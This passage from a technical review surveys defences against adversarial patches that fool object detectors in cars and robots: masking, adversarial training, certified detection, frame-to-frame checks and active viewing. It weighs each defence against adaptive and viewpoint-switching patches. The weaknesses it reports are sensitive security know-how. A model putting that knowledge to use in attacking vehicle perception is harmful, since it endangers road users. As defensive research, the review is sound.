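Liu and colleagues tested this defence on 1,000 COCO photographs, with a separate patch of 100 by 100 pixels computed for each one. Faster R-CNN's average precision on clean pictures was 49.0 with and without the defence. The patches lowered it to 14.4 without the defence and 45.0 with it. An adaptive attack lowered the defended score further, to 44.0. With JPEG compression, a much simpler defence, the adaptive attack lowered the score from 37.2 to 18.0. Most of the resistance came from training the segmenter on its own failures. Without either that training or shape completion, the score under adaptive attack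 was 18.7.

The physical result is less informative because the attack rarely worked even without the defence. On photographs of printed patches meant to create false objects, the defence lowered the attack's success rate from 7.97% to 2.17%, which matches a drop from 11 to 3 of the 138 photographs in the set.

A segmenter trained on noisy patterns may not recognise other kinds. In *PAD*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested such a segmenter on six natural-looking patches made by an image generator. For five of them, it located fewer than 2% of the copies. Their own method, also called PAD, needs no training. It looks for regions that share little information with their neighbours and that respond differently from the rest of the picture to being compressed again. A general-purpose segmentation model then traces their exact outlines.

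With one of the natural-looking patches, YOLOv5s had an average precision of 38 without a defence, 38 with the segmenter and 70 with PAD. PAD barely reduced performance on clean pictures. But these patches weren't designed to fool PAD, so the figures don't show how it would do against an adaptive attack. Jing and colleagues note that the compression clue is weaker for printed patches, because the camera records the patch and its surroundings together.

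PAD did badly on street scenes in an independent test in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*. On the Inria photographs, PAD lowered P3A's success rate from 23% to 18% by the stricter count. Across four driving datasets, the rate averaged 49% without PAD and 51% with it. In these high-resolution images, PAD often missed the patch, found only a small part of it, or painted over buildings behind the pedestrians.

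### Training the detector to resist

Patch training freezes the detector's weights and changes the picture. Adversarial training does both in turn:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\delta}\ L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

The inner step searches for the disturbance $\delta$ that most increases the detector's loss on image $x$ with correct boxes $y$. The outer step changes the weights $\theta$ to lower that loss.

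*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combines two kinds of disturbance in training. It places a patch at a random position on about half of the objects, divides the patch into 64 squares and keeps the 32 that affect the loss most. It also adds faint noise to the whole picture, changing each colour value by at most 4 on a scale from 0 to 255. Training took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for an earlier method that used only faint noise.

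Li and colleagues ran adaptive attacks against many defences for Faster R-CNN, including the segmenter from *Segment and Complete* and Jedi, which masks areas with unusually dense detail. The table gives average precision for people. The patch was made with Thys and colleagues' method, the repeating texture is AdvTexture, and the last column is for clothing with a pattern like ordinary camouflage.

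| Defence | Clean photographs | Patch | Repeating texture | Camouflage clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| Segment and Complete | 96 | 57 | 0 | 1 |
| Jedi | 92 | 64 | 2 | 1 |
| Training with faint noise only | 96 | 56 | 31 | 40 |
| PBCAT | 95 | 78 | 60 | 56 |

Masking helps against a patch but not against clothing that covers most of the body, partly because painting over all the clothing would remove most of the person too. Li and colleagues call Segment and Complete the best defence against the patch among those without adversarial training, but Jedi does 7 points better in their table.

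The segmenter also did worse here than in its original test, where it restored nearly all of the lost precision. The two tests used different photographs and patches. The patches here also lay on the people, so even a perfect mask would have covered part of each person.

Training on square patches alone did not help Faster R-CNN, which scored 35 against the patch, compared with 37 undefended. Adding the faint noise raised the score to 73, and choosing the most influential squares raised it to 78. The gains also depend on the detector. Against the patch, PBCAT raised the score of the transformer detector DN-DETR from 2 to 56, but that of the single-pass detector FCOS only from 54 to 58.

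Li and colleagues didn't test PBCAT on YOLO, because the method starts from a network that has already had adversarial training and none was available for the YOLO models. That limits what we can learn from PBCAT about switched patches, since nearly all the experiments with those patches attacked YOLO. The physical evidence is four videos of people in adversarial clothing. The hardened detector found the people in most frames, but Li and colleagues give no rate.

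### A guarantee for one patch

A defence that survives adaptive attacks may still fail against a better one, so certified detection replaces the test with a proof. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the picture. It blacks out each side of each line in turn and runs an ordinary detector on the 120 masked pictures that result. Unless the patch crosses every line, some of these pictures contain no trace of it, and the detector may recognise the object from the part that remains.

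ObjectSeeker then merges all the boxes, including those from the original picture. A patch can produce false boxes, and a false box could replace a correct one if the two are treated as duplicates. ObjectSeeker therefore deletes a box from a masked picture only if a box from the original picture has the same label and covers more than 60% of it.

Suppose the object has an area of 100 units and the correct box an area of 60, with 5 of those units outside the object. Any box that replaces it must cover more than 36 units of it, and more than 31 of those must lie on the object. In general, for an object $g$, a correct box $b$ and a threshold $\tau=0.6$, the share of the object that remains covered is more than

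$$\frac{\tau\,|b|-|b\setminus g|}{|g|},$$

where $|b|$ is the area of the box and $|b\setminus g|$ the part of it outside the object. ObjectSeeker certifies an object if, for every allowed position of the patch, at least one patch-free masked picture yields a box for which this number is above zero.

In the main test, the guarantee covers one square patch that takes up 1% of the picture. The output will contain a box that has the right label and overlaps the object at least slightly, whatever the patch shows and wherever it lies within the stated zone. The proof holds even against attackers who know everything about the defence, but it doesn't rule out additional false boxes. In YOLOv2's 416-pixel input, such a patch would be about 42 pixels wide, slightly larger than a 40-centimetre patch looks from four metres with the 60-degree camera in the earlier example.

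The table shows the share of objects that Xiang and colleagues could certify with the detector YOLOR. VOC is a collection of photographs with 20 types of object.

| Position of the patch | VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 58.9% | 41.5% |
| Close to the object | 46.7% | 28.8% |
| Overlapping the object | 18.0% | 15.5% |

With the settings used for these figures, the detector finds 80% of the objects in clean VOC pictures and 60% in clean COCO pictures. When the patch lies on the object, as it does in most of the experiments with cars and pedestrians, the guarantee therefore covers only about a quarter of the objects the detector normally finds. The detector may still find many of the others under attack, but this is not guaranteed.

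The defence slightly lowers accuracy on clean pictures, where average precision fell from 94.3 to 92.9 on VOC and from 70.3 to 69.3 on COCO. It also needs much more computing, because the detector has to process more than a hundred versions of each frame. Xiang and colleagues reached 25 frames per second with eight graphics cards and further optimisation.

The guarantee weakens quickly as patches are added. In a trial on 200 VOC images with two patches of 0.5% each, Xiang and colleagues could certify 51.7% of objects when the patches were far from the object, but only 5.1% when they could overlap it. The guarantee did not cover Jing and colleagues' images, which had a patch on every visible pedestrian. With one of their patches, YOLOv3's average precision was 65 without a defence and 29 with ObjectSeeker.

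### Checking one frame against another

The defences so far treat every frame as a separate picture. A video also contains earlier frames, and a car that was ahead half a second ago should usually still be there.

Mu (2024), in *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection*, uses this in a method called ADAV. It works in the following steps:

1. It compares the detector's raw output for the current frame with its output from half a second earlier.
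2. If the difference is below a threshold, it accepts the frame.
3. Otherwise it calculates which pixels contribute most to the difference and blacks out the regions where they are concentrated.
4. It runs the detector again and stores the cleaned output for later comparisons.

Mu pasted moving patches into 100 dashcam videos and tested ADAV on both the attacked and the original videos. ADAV raised YOLOv5s's average precision from 22 to 36 on the attacked videos and lowered it from 46 to 44 on the originals. ADAV ran at 56 frames per second on the originals and 20 on the attacked videos, so the second stage slows detection during an attack, when a car needs it to be fast.

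The first stage recognised 95% of frames with large patches but only 52% of those with small ones. For large patches, Mu's reported accuracy and precision imply that it also wrongly flagged nearly a fifth of the clean frames. These false alarms often do little harm, because the second stage finds nothing suspicious to black out.

The pasted patches moved randomly across the picture, whereas a real patch moves with the object it is attached to. Mu didn't run an adaptive attack, and ADAV assumes that the first half-second of video is clean. ADAV's 14-point gain is therefore much weaker evidence than the results of Liu and colleagues or Li and colleagues.

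### Checking labels and cameras

Another check compares an object's label with its movement. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) presents PercepGuard, a network that classifies a tracked object from its sequence of boxes. If the detector labels an object "person" but its boxes change like those of a passing car, PercepGuard raises an alarm. In real-world experiments with displayed and projected patches, it detected 96% of attacks on average.

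PercepGuard performed worse in other papers' tests. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), which presents a rival defence, tested it on 147 sequences in which YOLOv3 misclassified cars as pedestrians. PercepGuard scored 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that were correct. *FlyTrap* (2025), an attack on cameras that follow a target, was designed with such checks in mind, and PercepGuard detected only 2.8% of its attacks. PercepGuard is also meant to catch wrong labels, so it has no label to check when a patch hides an object completely.

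A later defence from the same group, *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024), examines an object's parts. Muller and colleagues report that an adaptive attack on VOGUES needs disturbances 30 times as strong as those in earlier attacks on object tracking.

*AD$^2$* trains a classifier to recognise inconsistencies between pictures from three cameras with overlapping views, taken at two successive times. A patch that works from one position may fail from another a metre away, so the detector may find a car in one camera's picture but not in a neighbouring camera's.

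Using more frames makes a check more reliable only under some conditions. *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data* (2023), which concerns classifiers rather than detectors, derives conditions under which using past frames works better than using a single frame. For example, if a check is right in 70% of single frames, a majority vote over three independent frames is right 78% of the time, but if the check is right in only 40%, the vote's accuracy falls to 35%.

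### Moving the camera to look again

A fixed patch works less well when the camera moves, and a robot or drone can use this as a defence. If the detection from the first view is doubtful, the robot or drone can move to a view where the patch looks narrower, is partly hidden, or falls outside the range of viewpoints it was trained for.

Tarchoun and colleagues' single-angle patch gives an idea of how much this could help. It hid 61% of people from its own angle but 8% from 30 degrees to one side. If the two results are independent, a camera that takes both views would miss about 5% of people. They may not be independent, because someone who is hard to detect from one angle may also be hard to detect from the other. The combined rate would be at most 8%, which would happen if everyone missed in the second view was also missed in the first.

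*Embodied Active Defense* (2024) turns this idea into a trained system. The system moves through a scene, combines each new view with earlier ones, and uses the result to decide where to look next. It is trained on a broad range of substitute patches so that it doesn't learn to recognise only one attack's patterns. According to its abstract, it reduces attack success by 95% across patches from unseen attacks. If that is a relative reduction, an attack that used to succeed 80% of the time would succeed 4% of the time.

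The successor, *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025), also explores its surroundings to gather more information about the target object. Both approaches need time and room to move. A warehouse robot can move around a shelf, but a car that has to brake within a second has only the views its cameras capture along its path.

### How switching affects these defences

None of these defences appears to have a published test against a patch that switches with the viewpoint. The displayed and projected patches in PercepGuard's experiments use similar technology, but the 96% concerns wrong labels and doesn't show how well the defence works against switching. Most of what follows is therefore inferred from how the defences work.

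Masking and adversarial training don't need a constant pattern, because they process every frame separately. Liu and colleagues computed a new patch for every photograph, which is like a switched patch with a different pattern in every frame. An ideal switched patch of the same size and in the same position couldn't do better, because it has to use each pattern for many frames. The defended detector scored 44.0 under this attack, which is encouraging but indirect evidence for these defences, since the patches were digital and the pictures didn't come from a video.

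Li and colleagues ran a similar test with patches computed for each object in COCO photographs. Average precision across all object types was 18 without a defence and 38 with PBCAT. Their better-known score of 78 comes from using a single patch on all the photographs, so it may overstate how well the defended detector would resist several specialised patterns.

ObjectSeeker's guarantee holds for every possible patch content in each frame, so it covers switching between frames without needing a test. The number of patches matters more, because the guarantee for one patch no longer applies when the camera sees both screens on a car, as Hoory and colleagues' camera did at some angles, unless a single area within the size limit covers both.

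Mu writes that dynamically generated patches "are still bound by the temporal consistency check", but didn't test this. The argument is plausible, since ADAV compares the detector's outputs and not the patterns. If the car reappears for a few frames at a switch, these frames may give ADAV a better reference for the next comparison. Switching could also help PercepGuard, because a car whose label keeps changing is suspicious however it moves. This could happen with the mixture of labels in one of Hoory and colleagues' tests.

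Active viewing is the defence most likely to depend on a constant pattern. It relies on a new angle exposing a weakness, whereas a switched patch is meant to show a suitable pattern at each angle. If a switched patch could hide 61% of people from each angle in the example above, and the results were independent, a camera that took both views would miss 37% of them instead of 5%. Assuming 61% at the second angle is pessimistic, because a separate pattern for that angle might also fail there.

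Using several cameras at once avoids much of this problem, because a pattern chosen for one camera is wrong for another that sees the same screen from a very different angle. Two cameras on the same vehicle may be too close together for this to help, but a roadside camera and a car's camera might be far enough apart.

Switching may also give a masking program more chances to find the patch. If the program has a 60% chance of recognising each pattern, independently of the others, it has a 60% chance of finding a fixed patch but a 94% chance of finding at least one of three switched patterns. A system that stores the location of a detected patch could keep treating that area as suspect after the pattern changes, but none of the masking defences described here does this.

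The switch could be a warning sign. At walking pace the view hardly changes between frames, so a printed patch looks almost the same in consecutive frames once the program has aligned them. Two unrelated patterns with evenly spread brightness values would differ on average by a third of the full brightness range. An alarm could be triggered by such jumps on a surface that otherwise moves like part of a car.

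Ordinary traffic would also set off such an alarm, because buses carry screens, brake lights come on, and reflections slide across windows and paint. Measuring how well the alarm distinguishes these changes from an adversarial switch would require testing it on ordinary street video as well as on attacks.
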